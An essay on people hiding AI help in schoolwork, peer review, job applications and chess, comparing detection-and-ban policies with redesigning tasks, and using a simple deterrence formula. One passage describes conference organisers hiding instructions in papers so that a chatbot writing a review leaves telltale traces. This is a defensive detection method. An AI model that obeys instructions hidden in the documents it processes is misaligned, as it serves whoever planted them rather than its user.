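# Removing the payoff versus policing: two answers to undisclosed AI assistance

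## What undisclosed AI assistance is and why people hide it

Undisclosed AI assistance is the hidden use of AI where the rules of a task forbid it or require people to declare it. Online chess players were cheating this way long before ChatGPT, using chess engines, programs that find far better moves than any human can. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hidden assistance became possible for almost anything a person might write. Schools, employers, gaming sites, journals and research funders respond in two broad ways. Policing means banning AI use or requiring its disclosure, then finding and punishing breaches. It often relies on a detector, which is software that estimates whether text, code or moves came from an AI. Removing the payoff means changing the task, the rules or the reward so that hidden AI use brings no advantage.

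### Hidden, declared and permitted use

The definition requires both a rule and concealment, and either can be hard to establish. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, sorted the January 2025 author guidelines of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without any declaration, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. So an author who uses a chatbot to smooth a manuscript's English and doesn't mention it breaks a ban at 27 journals, may break a disclosure rule at 3,556, and breaks no rule at the rest. If the author discloses the use in the acknowledgements, only the 27 journals with a ban have grounds to object.

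Very few authors disclose AI assistance. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed help from an AI tool. In the first quarter of 2025, roughly 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for each one that declared it. The other 39 are not necessarily cases of cheating, because the method estimates AI content across groups of papers and cannot separate light polishing from ghostwriting. He and Bu also suggest that some authors do not know the rules or cannot tell how much use triggers them, so they may break the rules without trying to hide anything.

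More authors disclose AI use when they are asked directly. At the machine learning conference ICLR, 64% of submissions in 2026 included a statement on AI use, and the 2027 edition made a section on it compulsory. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of those new sections. None reported working without AI. In 61, the authors admitted only to using AI for the text or similar chores, and in 24 they described an AI that had done research work largely on its own.

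### What the hidden user gains, and who pays

A student who hides AI help in an exam gets a grade for knowledge they may not have, which harms classmates graded on the same curve and employers who later trust the degree. A job applicant who passes off a chatbot's letter, coding test solution or answers as their own gains an interview or offer at the expense of a better candidate, and an employer who hires them pays for a skill they lack. A chess player who secretly consults an engine takes rating points, and sometimes prize money, from their opponent.

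In publishing, an author produces papers with less work, and a peer reviewer who gives the manuscript to a chatbot saves an afternoon. Readers then trust claims that nobody checked, and the authors under review don't get the expert reading they were owed. Grant applicants can submit more proposals and polish them more, so reviewers have more to read and a funder's money may go to the best-presented project instead of the best one.

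### Work as a signal

In most of these settings, somebody has to judge a quality that nobody can see directly, such as ability or effort, from work that was hard to produce. Economists call such work a signal. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket because the employer commits to a wage before finding out how productive the worker is. Until then, the employer has to rely on observable facts about the applicant. Spence used the word "signal" only for facts that applicants can change by spending time, effort or money, and his main example was education.

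A signal sorts people only if it costs the less able more. Spence showed this with an example in which some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached level 1.5 and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies to that level nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employer's assumption that educated workers are worth more. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

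A tailored application letter can sort candidates in the same way as education. Candidates who understood the job used to write one in an hour, while those who didn't took much longer or gave up. If a chatbot merely made both groups ten times faster, an employer could in principle restore the sorting by asking for ten times as much. But if it brings both groups down to the same few minutes, no threshold separates them. The psychologist Tom Stafford takes the same condition from evolutionary biology, where a reliable signal has to be harder for fakers to produce than for the honest. His *When trusted signals collapse* gives the example of a freelance marketplace where bids stopped helping employers pick good workers once AI was writing them.

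Disclosure alone does not fix this, because an employer who learns that all two hundred applicants had AI help still cannot rank them by their letters. A ban would make the letters useful for comparing applicants again, but only to the extent that applicants obey it.

### The decision to hide

Let g be the gain from hidden use over honest work, and c the cost of hiding it: rewriting the machine's sentences, keeping a second device out of sight, worrying. Let p be the chance that the institution catches the user and makes the charge stick, and F the penalty, in the same units as the gain. A hidden user then expects

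g − c − pF.

Honest people face a risk too, because institutions make mistakes. If q is the chance that an honest person suffers the penalty after a false accusation, that person expects −qF. Hidden use is deterred when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

g − c < (p − q)F.

Suppose hidden AI use brings a gain of 10, hiding it takes away 1, a penalty takes away 100, and one honest person in a hundred is wrongly penalized. The honest person expects −1. With a 5% chance of being caught, the hidden user expects 10 − 1 − 5 = +4, so hiding is the better choice. Raising that chance to 12% lowers the hidden user's expected result to −3, while keeping it at 5% and cutting the gain to 4 lowers the result to −2. Either change makes honesty the better choice. The two options break even at a 10% chance of being caught if the gain stays at 10, or at a gain of 5 if the chance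 stays at 5%.

Policing changes the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F), while redesigning the task, the rules or the reward changes the gain from hiding AI use (g). If detection stays at 5%, a harsher penalty alone would deter hiding only if F rose from 100 to more than 225, which would also more than double the honest person's expected loss.

False accusations weaken deterrence directly, because q is subtracted from p. Suppose the institution still catches 12% of hidden users, but with a cruder detector that has a higher false positive rate (the share of honest work it wrongly flags), so it punishes four honest people in a hundred instead of one. Honest people now expect −4 while hidden users still expect −3, so hiding is again the better choice.

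This reasoning belongs to the economics of crime, whose modern form dates from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, available in a later volume as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more than they would by spending the same time and effort elsewhere. On this view, offenders face different costs and benefits from other people but need not have different basic motives. Becker concluded that higher legal earnings reduce crime even without more police. The same applies to exams and job applications, because g measures the advantage over honest work, so anything that makes honest work more rewarding reduces g.

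The false-accusation term came later. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, credit the economist Ivan Png with showing in 1986 that acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both weaken deterrence. They have no separate term for the cost of hiding, which the version above subtracts from the gain. In their model the two errors do equal damage if people are indifferent to risk. Most people are risk-averse, and Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, worked out that wrongful punishment hurts such people more because an innocent person has no illicit gain to offset it. They then ran laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under different error rates. Both errors encouraged theft, and punishing the innocent encouraged it more. The effect was in the direction the formula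 predicts, though a laboratory theft game is quite different from a term paper.

The q belongs in the formula despite a serious objection from Lando's (2004) *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, which questioned whether punishing the innocent lowers deterrence at all. The argument works for mistakes about who committed an evident crime. A court can wrongly convict a burglar of somebody else's burglary just as it can convict an innocent bystander, so people face the same risk whether or not they commit a crime, and it doesn't affect their choice. AI detectors make a different kind of mistake, flagging a breach where none took place. A student can escape that risk only by cheating, because the flag would then be correct.

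### Why people hide harmless use

The hidden users discussed so far stood to gain by deceiving a selector. Many people also conceal help that no selector would mind, such as a grammar check, or help that their employer actively encourages. The formula needs one change to cover them. Someone who has already used AI harmlessly can declare it and lose some standing, d, or stay silent and expect to lose c + pF. Suppose they would lose 3 units of standing by declaring and 1 by hiding, and a missing declaration carries a 5% chance of a 20-unit penalty. Silence then has an expected loss of 2, so they do better by hiding. This explanation depends on whether declaring AI use actually lowers a person's standing.

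People expect others to think less of them for using AI at work. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, people who imagined using an AI tool expected colleagues to find them lazier and less competent than did people who imagined using a conventional tool, and they were less willing to tell anyone. In later experiments, observers did rate AI users as lazier and less competent. In a hiring task with real incentives (also described in the team's 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*), participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

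People who disclose AI use are also trusted less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found this consistently across the thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), with tasks from analytics to creative writing. Evaluators placed less trust in people even when the disclosure mentioned only proofreading. That result matters most for harmless use, because it suggests that readers react to the mention of AI with little regard to what the AI did.

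Most of this evidence comes from ratings of invented people. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the fear of looking dependent on AI where money was at stake. The study hired 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations, and an evaluator's feedback would decide who got a second job at double pay. For some workers the evaluator saw only their accuracy, and for others also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose reliance was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest, and they were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent, even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge only their expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Their worry had some basis, since returning workers who rated one another penalised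 three extra adopted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

These workers cut their AI use because they could not hide it, but people often hide it when they can. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study with 19 computing students, most participants concealed their AI use from classmates and instructors, and some closed tabs or dimmed their screens when others came near. Respondents to a survey on everyday tasks, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), worried that a plain label would lead readers to assume they had done no work, and were more willing to disclose if they could explain how limited the help had been. Disclosure can also reveal unrelated personal information, since a researcher who admits to using AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*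 (2026) raises this risk about its own proposals for more disclosure.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on who is judging. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) analyzed 990 evaluations from 261 people. Disclosure lowered readers' opinions most for social and personal writing, and less among readers who knew AI well. In code review at a large Chinese technology company, engineers who had not adopted AI tools gave lower ratings to colleagues who used them, while adopters hardly did. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom generated code with AI, to review identical snippets with and without a note that the author had used AI. The note did not detectably change how competent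 they thought the author was, although a junior job title lowered their opinion. Some reviewers may have missed the note, since the researchers did not check whether everyone had read it, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company.

AI reviewers follow a similar pattern. Leysen and colleagues gave six of them 150 ICLR submissions and changed only the statement on AI use. Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research did not significantly lower any reviewer's rating, but stating that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's average.

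Hiding AI use is risky because somebody else may reveal it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, an account of the trust experiments, Schilke and Reimann report that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Disclosure can also help when a detector wrongly flags a paper for breaking an AI rule, because the author's earlier statement is evidence of how much AI they used.

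## The case for detecting and banning

In *A brief update*, Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, describes starting to use an AI detector after two years of arguing against them. Mills changed course after a first-year student kept submitting work that was clearly not his own. The student produced a document history that showed him typing the text, perhaps with the help of an autotyper, a program that enters ready-made text keystroke by keystroke. He confessed only when he realised that he would get no credit and that, if he appealed, the college would run his writing through a detector. Mills liked the student and did not think an A for a chatbot's paper would do him any good.

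Mills still thinks the best protection is a course that students want to do for its own sake, and uses detection as one measure among many. Other teachers, conference organisers and gaming sites rely more on policing. Their reasons differ, and each depends on different facts being true.

### Work that has to be unaided

Teachers assign a first-year essay on Plato to train the student, not to advance the study of Plato, so an essay by a chatbot misses the purpose however good it is. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2025), in *Why We’re Not Using AI in This Course, Despite Its Obvious Benefits*, tells students that a university is "a gym for your mind", where sending a robot to lift the weights would be pointless. Lin grants that AI saves time and can raise grades, and he does not object to using it in jobs where the product matters more than the learning.

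*Banning student AI use will let original thinking flourish again* (Deborah Rogers, 2026) reports some support for a ban from a creative writing class at the University of Maine. Students worked without devices for half a semester and then, following university guidelines, used AI to refine their drafts. After a few assignments they asked to go back to working without devices, complaining that AI was doing too much of their thinking. This was a single class in a subject that attracts people who like to write, so other students may not respond the same way.

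Chess players can object to engines without claiming that engines harm learning. They want a contest between two people, so Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* (2024) requires every move to be the player's own. What counts as help is a convention. The site lets players consult opening books in games that last for days but not in live ones, and one master who confessed to using an engine in the slower games argued that the rules there should allow it.

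The chairs of the position paper track at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) applied similar reasoning to research. Position papers argue for a view, and the chairs required people to write them, limiting AI to copy-editing and similar small changes. They held that AI-written argument does little for the research community, partly because slick text can fail to say what the writers meant.

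The factual question for the essay is whether students learn more by writing without AI than by using it well. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Lin's defence of the ban, compared the ban to a gym with only free weights. He thought some gyms should be like that, but that a well-designed machine can train muscles that free weights hardly reach. The question for the position paper is whether readers get less from a text that an AI wrote and a human checked.

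Even if unaided work is better, that doesn't mean institutions should rely on detection to get it. Rogers found that the device-free classroom removed the need for policing. But most students in a large film course handed in AI-written critiques for homework.

### Protecting people who follow the rules

When one person hides AI use in a competition, the others have more reason to do the same. Suppose a scholarship goes to the ten best of a hundred students. The fifth-best student wins it without help and gains nothing by using AI. If six weaker students use AI to overtake that student, the student drops to eleventh and could win the scholarship back by secretly using AI too. The gain from hiding, g in the deterrence formula, therefore depends on how many other people cheat. If an institution catches all but five cheats, this student still places in the top ten and has no reason to cheat.

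Chess.com tells its players that suspecting an opponent of using an engine is no excuse for using one themselves. It tells them to report the opponent instead, which is reasonable only if the site acts on reports. One titled player whose account the site closed, quoted in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, wrote, "I used Stockfish [a chess engine], I was sure others were using it too." The philosopher Eddy Nahmias made a related point about grades. Commenting on Lin (2025) in *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom*, he listed harm to classmates among the reasons to give students, because cheating distorts what everybody's grades mean.

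This case for policing assumes that people cheat partly because they expect others to, and that enforcement changes that expectation. The chess player's confession is weak evidence, because the player was asking for another chance and had good reason to offer an excuse. Publicity about enforcement could also either raise or lower the expectation. Chess.com says that fewer than one percent of players cheat, which should reassure honest players, but it also announces that it closes about 100,000 accounts a month, which a nervous player might take as proof that cheating is widespread.

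### Who pays for the checking

The NeurIPS chairs objected above all that submitting AI-written text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto other people. They accepted that an author could use a chatbot only to rephrase human ideas and then verify every line. But a reviewer of an obviously AI-generated paper cannot tell whether its author did so, and must either check everything or trust the author's declaration. The chairs thought too many submissions appeared to break the rule for declarations to be enough.

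The chairs therefore placed the burden of proof on authors. They wanted heavy users of AI to keep records showing which ideas came first and who checked the result, because they did not think the research community should have to sort careful users from careless ones. They expect conferences to ask for such records routinely in future. They also raised a question of credit, since readers cannot know whose ideas they are praising.

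Teachers have the same complaint on a smaller scale. Nahmias tells students that reading and grading chatbot output wastes the teacher's time.

This reason justifies a ban on AI prose only if the prose is a good guide to whether anyone checked the content. The chairs gave no measurement of how much longer reviewers spend on AI-written papers or how many more mistakes they find in them. Their rule also fits the worry imperfectly. It allowed AI in the research behind a paper, so an author could comply by writing up an unchecked AI result by hand. An author who had verified every line of an AI-written draft would still break the rule.

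### Holding people to a rule they accepted

An organiser who punishes a broken promise doesn't have to show that the AI did any damage. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) came closest to this position in 2026. It let reviewers choose between a policy that banned large language models entirely and one that allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Only reviewers who had chosen the ban, or had said that either policy would do, worked under it. When some of them used AI anyway, the organisers rejected papers that those reviewers had submitted to the conference.

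Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, discuss reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and then used it. They say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and that the field most needed to protect its members' trust in one another. The rule also protected a choice that authors had made. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) surveyed past reviewers before writing the rules, and report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about half of those who replied would, as authors, require reviews without AI. Only 74 of the 500 people they asked replied.

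Consent matters only if people understood the rule and could have refused it. ICML's reviewers had a real choice, although anyone who wanted AI kept away from their own paper had to be willing to review without it. Students usually have to accept the teacher's rule to take the course. Lin tries to make up for this by assigning the reasons for the ban as the first reading and inviting students to argue with them. People may also misunderstand the rule. The NeurIPS chairs conceded that terms such as "copy-editing" are inherently ambiguous, and their track had a different AI policy from the main conference. He and Bu suggest that some journal authors don't know which uses they must declare.

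A total ban is at least easy to understand. Lin rejected rules such as "AI for this but not for that" because they send mixed messages and invite abuse. Partial bans are also harder to enforce. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) bases its conclusion on 50,156 reviews with different mixtures of human and AI work, including some that a program had paraphrased to evade detectors. The ICML organisers knew that some detection tools would be useless to them once they allowed polishing.

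The organisers still allowed it for reviewers outside the ban. About 70% of respondents to their surveys said they were likely to polish reviews with AI, and about 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. The organisers concluded that a uniform ban was probably wrong for a community of volunteers. They also admitted they could not realistically enforce parts of the permissive policy and would have to trust reviewers to follow them.

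### Imperfect detection and heavy penalties

Institutions don't have to catch most hidden users if the penalty is heavy enough. In the earlier example, an institution had to catch 10% of hidden users to break even, but with a penalty ten times as heavy, it would have to catch only 1.9%. Some institutions already use severe penalties. A conference can reject a paper that took months to write, and Chess.com can publicly label an account as closed for cheating and ban the player for life after further violations.

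But the honest person's expected loss also rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, as much as the cheat hoped to gain. To bring it back to 1, the institution has to cut wrongful penalties from one honest person in a hundred to one in a thousand. It could then break even by catching just 1% of hidden users. Heavy penalties can make up for missed cheats, but only if false accusations are very rare.

Chess.com's Fair Play team says it chooses its false positive rate deliberately, because requiring near-certainty would let tens of thousands of cheats keep playing, while a loose standard would close many innocent players' accounts. The NeurIPS chairs set thresholds meant to keep false positives low but still expected borderline cases. At ICML, a person checked every flagged review before the organisers acted.

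The ICML organisers' most damaging concession is that reviewers could easily get round their detection method. They had hidden instructions in each paper that would make a chatbot leave traces in its review, which might catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", such as pasting in a paper and copying out the answer. The chance of detection in the formula is an average, and it may be close to zero for a reviewer who rewords the chatbot's output. If that reviewer's chance of being caught is lower than an honest reviewer's risk of being falsely accused, a harsher penalty makes honesty less attractive.

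Policing still takes time from careful users, who have to rewrite the output to hide it. If disguising it takes nearly as long as doing the work, few will bother. The case for policing therefore depends on careful hiding being rare or laborious, and neither is certain. Joseph Reagle (2026), who teaches a course on digital communication, warned students who had handed in AI prose that a detector would check their next assignments, and felt almost as if he were coaching them to be dishonest. One student did appear to edit the text until it passed.

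Mills responds to a flag more leniently, by talking with the student. Students who can discuss the essay, show how they wrote it and deny using AI get the benefit of the doubt. Those who can't discuss their writing have to redo it. Mills never treats the detector's result as firm evidence, so an honest student who is wrongly flagged has an uncomfortable meeting but keeps their grade. There were many such meetings in autumn 2025, when the software flagged far more essays than before, and Mills often apologised. Even so, no student opposed detection in an anonymous survey at the end of the term, though Mills acknowledges that some may not have trusted the anonymity.

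Under this approach, a detector only needs to give a teacher information that reading the essay would not. Mills thinks detectors do this, citing research that teachers are worse at recognising AI writing than they believe and that some detectors are fairly accurate on AI text that students paste in unchanged.

### Acting before the alternatives are ready

Lin chose a ban partly because it was the easiest option for overworked teachers. Redesigning assignments takes time, most lecturers have no training in it, and schools give them little support. The new assignments may also be worse than the essays they replace. A popular idea is to have students find the errors in a chatbot's essay, but Lin points out that a student can have a second chatbot do this. Mills adds that teachers have fewer options in online courses without fixed class times, and that many working-class students and parents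 could not attend college without these courses.

The NeurIPS chairs also presented their rule as a first step, needed to build norms before irresponsible AI use damaged peer review further. In education, the most confident recent version of this view comes from the writing professor Erik Ofgang (2026), in *4 Steps To Prevent AI Writing Schools and Universities Should Take*. Ofgang credits individual teachers with inventing assignments that AI does badly, but thinks education as a whole has treated AI writing as an unconquerable evil rather than a fixable problem, and lacks a shared commitment to fighting it. Ofgang first proposes that institutions embrace watermarks, hidden patterns in a chatbot's output that software can recognise. Rogers, who also wants a ban, is less hopeful, because "humaniser" programs that disguise AI text keep weakening detectors.

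Whether policing is the quicker answer depends on how long redesign takes and how well enforcement works in the meantime. Rogers went device-free within one semester, but that requires in-person classes. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* (Reagle, 2026) describes a term in which Reagle checked every reading response with the detector Pangram and gave zeros for AI work. Pangram flagged far fewer responses, though Reagle could not tell whether students had stopped using AI or had become better at hiding it. An unprecedented number of students left Reagle's courses in the first week, after hearing the policy, and the spring evaluations were Reagle's lowest since 2019. Reagle concluded that "this isn't tenable" and plans to replace the polished written responses with short questions and in-class quizzes in autumn 2027.

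## The case for removing the payoff

Reagle turned to redesign only after a term of policing, but supporters of redesign think institutions should start by changing the task. They take their terms from *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025), which distinguishes two kinds of change to an assessment. A discursive change alters only the instructions, for example by banning AI or asking for a declaration, and students can ignore it. A structural change alters how the task works, so that students can hardly complete it without showing the ability the teacher wants to see. Western Carolina University's guide for teachers, *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026), repeats one of the paper's structural examples, in which a tutor signs off lab work at a checkpoint during the assessment.

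### Rules that nobody can enforce

Corbin and colleagues mainly criticize "traffic light" schemes, which label each assignment red, amber or green according to how much AI it allows. Drivers who run a red light risk a fine or a crash, but a student who ignores a red label on a take-home essay may risk very little, and the marker still grades the essay as if the student had obeyed. Corbin and colleagues call this an "enforcement illusion". They also think such schemes can put obedient students at a disadvantage, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* (2025).

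The argument concerns unenforceable rules, so it is weaker wherever a teacher can enforce one, just as traffic lights work on roads, where they are enforced. Mills, who finds detectors useful, could accept the distinction and still ban chatbots.

Carrigan (2026) objects that clear rules are useful even when nobody can enforce them. They give teachers and students a reason to talk about AI, which lets shared norms develop, and they allow a university to write more precise misconduct procedures. Carrigan also quotes Corbin and colleagues' worry that writing rules takes time away from redesign. Lin, equally short of time, chose a ban because it was quicker. A university with enough staff could do both, so this disagreement is partly about what to do first.

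So far most institutions have taken the quicker route of setting rules on AI use instead of redesigning assessments. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) coded 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British. Of these, 17 centred on disclosure, only 7 centred on redesign, and 20 combined several approaches. Most of the policies listed in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) also rely on rules and instructions.

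### Three ways to remove the payoff

An institution can keep AI out by supervising the work. In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe doing this in an engineering computing course at George Washington University, after students had used chatbots to get high homework marks without learning much. They examined 58 students in ten half-hour sessions, with five or six students at a table. Each student drew a question from a paper bag, then wrote the code on a shared screen while explaining it aloud. In the deterrence formula, watching the students makes AI use harder to hide (c) and more likely to be detected (p). Requiring an explanation also lowers the gain (g), because a student who copies an answer still has to account for it.

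A second option is to let everyone use AI, which removes the gain from using it secretly because honest people can use the same help. Some correspondence chess organisers let players consult engines, and the AI company Anthropic has let job applicants use AI in a take-home engineering test. This works only if people have similar tools, since a student who pays for a better model still has an advantage, though not a secret one. The University of Sydney, which does not let teachers ban AI in unsupervised work, plans to give its students ChatGPT Edu, according to iTnews' *University of Sydney to roll out ChatGPT Edu to students*.

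Institutions can also keep the task and reduce what people gain from it. The NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) announced that schools may set only one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification in New South Wales, worth at most 15% of the marks for school-based assessment. If take-home work had previously counted for 40% of those marks, and hidden AI use in it brought the gain of 10 from the earlier example, the new limit would reduce that gain to 3.75, assuming the gain is proportional to the marks. This is below the break-even gain of 5 in the earlier example, where the chance of detection was 5%, so honesty becomes the better choice even though the school detects no more cheating.

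That calculation leaves out the time a student saves by having a chatbot write the task, which is the same whether the task counts for 40% or 15% of the grade. Lowering the weight also gives honest students less reason to work hard on it. A school could go further and stop counting the document altogether. The US National Institutes of Health and the preprint server arXiv instead limit how many proposals or papers a person can submit.

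### Proof and false accusations

Supporters say that redesign spares institutions from proving anyone guilty, and so from accusing honest people. This is truest where everyone may use AI, although Sydney still asks students to acknowledge their use, so a student who conceals it can commit a breach but gains no marks by doing so. A limit on submissions also needs no judgement about authorship, because an administrator only has to count them. But if a teacher reduces the marks for a task and still bans AI in the one take-home essay that remains, somebody has to decide whether each student obeyed, although a mistake now harms an innocent student less.

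The claim fits supervision least well. Barba and Stegner wanted validity, meaning how far a test measures what it should, to come from the students' performance and not from prohibition. But they still prohibited students from asking a chatbot to write code, though students could ask it to explain an error message, and a co-instructor watched their screens for chat windows. Supervisors can also misread what they see, but unlike a detector, they have seen the student do something and can ask about it on the spot.

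### What happens as AI improves

Detectors have to keep up with each new model and with the programs that disguise its output. A cap on submissions does not have this problem, nor does a rule that lets everyone use AI. Supervision does not depend on how well AI writes either, but supervisors have to keep devices out of the room, so they must keep up with new hardware. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an expert called a New Zealand case the tip of the iceberg and warned that banning the technology would not solve the assessment problem.

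The claim fails for a popular kind of redesign, in which teachers look for tasks that AI does badly. Ansari calls the added difficulty "friction" and separates it from "assurance", which comes from checking the student directly. Ansari's example is an assignment to describe the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory in 500 words, which a chatbot can do in seconds. A teacher could instead ask students to compare the theory with a rival one and apply both to a case supplied in class. That adds friction, because the case is not in the chatbot's training data, but the chatbot can still draft a plausible answer. If students also defend their choices in a short conversation, the teacher can check whether they understand what they handed in.

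Realistic tasks are a common form of friction, but Kofinas (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Academic Integrity of Authentic Assessments*, found that making an assessment more authentic neither kept AI out nor helped markers detect it. Requiring plans and drafts is somewhat better because a teacher can see the work develop, but Ansari points out that students can reconstruct these afterwards. The document history that Mills's student produced did not prove authorship either.

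A change can be structural in Corbin and colleagues' sense and still not last. Supplying a new case changes the task but may work for only a year. The tutor's signature in the laboratory depends much less on what the latest model can do.

### Measuring what matters

Many supporters see cheating as a secondary problem. Their main concern is that a mark should show what a student can do. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Students with unguided access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, then about 17% lower on an unaided exam in the same session. Their practice marks would have misled a teacher even if every student had declared the AI help and broken no rule. Catching cheats would not have solved this problem, but the supervised exam revealed it.

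Supervised tests have their own validity problems. In the conversational exam, each student had about five minutes to answer two questions, one from each of two banks of thirty. The answers are good evidence of what the student could do on those two questions, but weaker evidence about the rest of the course and little evidence of how the student would handle a long project.

Open tasks can include long projects, but their marks measure what a person and an AI produce together. Those marks are useful to an employer who will let the person use AI and wants to know how good the result will be, but they don't show whether the person could notice the AI's mistakes unless the task tests for that.

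Rationing does not improve measurement. A funder that accepts fewer proposals from each applicant has less to read, but AI may have polished each one as much as before. A school that reduces an essay's weight makes the final grade more trustworthy only if it moves the marks to a better measure of students' work.

Ansari also considers peer review, where nobody could realistically supervise thousands of volunteers. Editors would instead judge a review by its quality and ignore how much of it a person typed, an idea Ansari calls plausible but under-examined. Somebody would still have to read the paper carefully enough to tell a good review from one that is merely fluent, which is the kind of checking that the NeurIPS chairs did not want authors to pass on to others.

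### Sydney's two lanes

An institution can supervise some tasks and allow AI in the rest. The University of Sydney has done this since the second semester of 2025 and calls it the two-lane approach. Liu, who wrote *Talk is cheap* with two others, has presented the policy for the university, so the approach and the theory behind it come partly from the same person.

The University of Sydney's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* divides assessments into "secure" and "open". Secure assessments, such as written exams, practical tests and conversations about a scenario, take place in person under supervision, and examiners decide whether students may use AI in them. Open assessments, such as essays, portfolios and dissertations, are unsupervised, and teachers cannot prohibit AI in them. Not every course unit needs both kinds, but every student must take both over a degree.

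The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rejects traffic-light restrictions on AI use in open tasks, because restrictions that can't be enforced damage validity. It suggests that teachers instead present AI uses as a menu and advise students which choices will help them learn.

Students could then let a chatbot do all the open work. The university replies that students who bypass the learning will fail the secure assessments that test it. In the humanities, for example, students might learn methods of reading texts in units with only open tasks, and later take a final unit with supervised writing and an oral assessment. Using a chatbot to write essays still saves time and may earn marks, but it no longer gets the student a degree.

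This depends on students looking that far ahead. Someone who discovers in the final year that they cannot analyse a text has missed the chance to learn how in time for the later courses that needed it. For this reason, the university recommends spreading secure assessments through a degree. It suggests that one could be a task students must pass at the end of each year, with more than one attempt.

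The system is still unfinished. When the rules took effect, the University of Sydney expected whole degrees to take two or three years to comply, starting with final-year assessments. Its Green Paper of August 2026, *Education in the age of AI*, describes academic integrity as "a design challenge" and says that staff should use secure assessment "only where necessary", chiefly when students progress to harder work and when they graduate. Some introductory units could become pass/fail. To graduate, students would have to meet a minimum standard on every outcome of the degree, so a strong essay could not make up for a skill they lacked.

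Other Australian universities have taken up the idea. The University of Newcastle planned secure strategies for all its courses by 2026. Curtin University disabled the AI detector in the plagiarism software Turnitin from 1 January 2026 and advises teachers against banning AI in unsupervised work.

The approach also has critics who accept supervision. Curtis, whose argument Ansari discusses, says universities need a third lane, where students may use AI within limits. A first-year student might be allowed to check grammar with a chatbot but not to generate an argument, which seems a reasonable limit. Curtis would enforce the limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari doubts that a limit on unsupervised work means much without a direct check on the student. Having only two lanes needlessly rules out a useful kind of assignment if Curtis is right about enforcement,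 but if Ansari is right, the third lane needs so much checking that it is almost a secure one.

### What supporters concede about cost

Sydney's own staff describe genuinely secure assessment as "expensive, intrusive, and inconvenient", and expect the workload to grow. They have already had to think about AI in glasses, pins and hearing aids. Yet the university argues that the two-lane approach will reduce workload, because teachers can stop trying to secure every assessment. Both could be true if each secure assessment takes more work but a degree contains fewer of them. Workload would then fall only if departments gave up tests they already run, and they may want to keep those and add new ones.

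Barba and Stegner call the design of their exam "laborious". The ten sessions took 15 hours of staff time across three staff, or about a quarter of an hour per student. A single examiner giving each student a private half-hour would have needed 29 hours. The group format therefore takes little staff time for an oral exam, but a course with 580 students would still need 150 hours of examining for each round, and Barba and Stegner held two. Some students also thought it unfair that their questions came out of a bag.

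Ansari also raises a problem for students who write in a second language. Replacing detectors with oral exams removes the risk that software will wrongly flag them, but they may do worse when they have to speak. Ansari suggests letting them show the same reasoning in another supervised format, such as a written scenario, which means still more work for staff.

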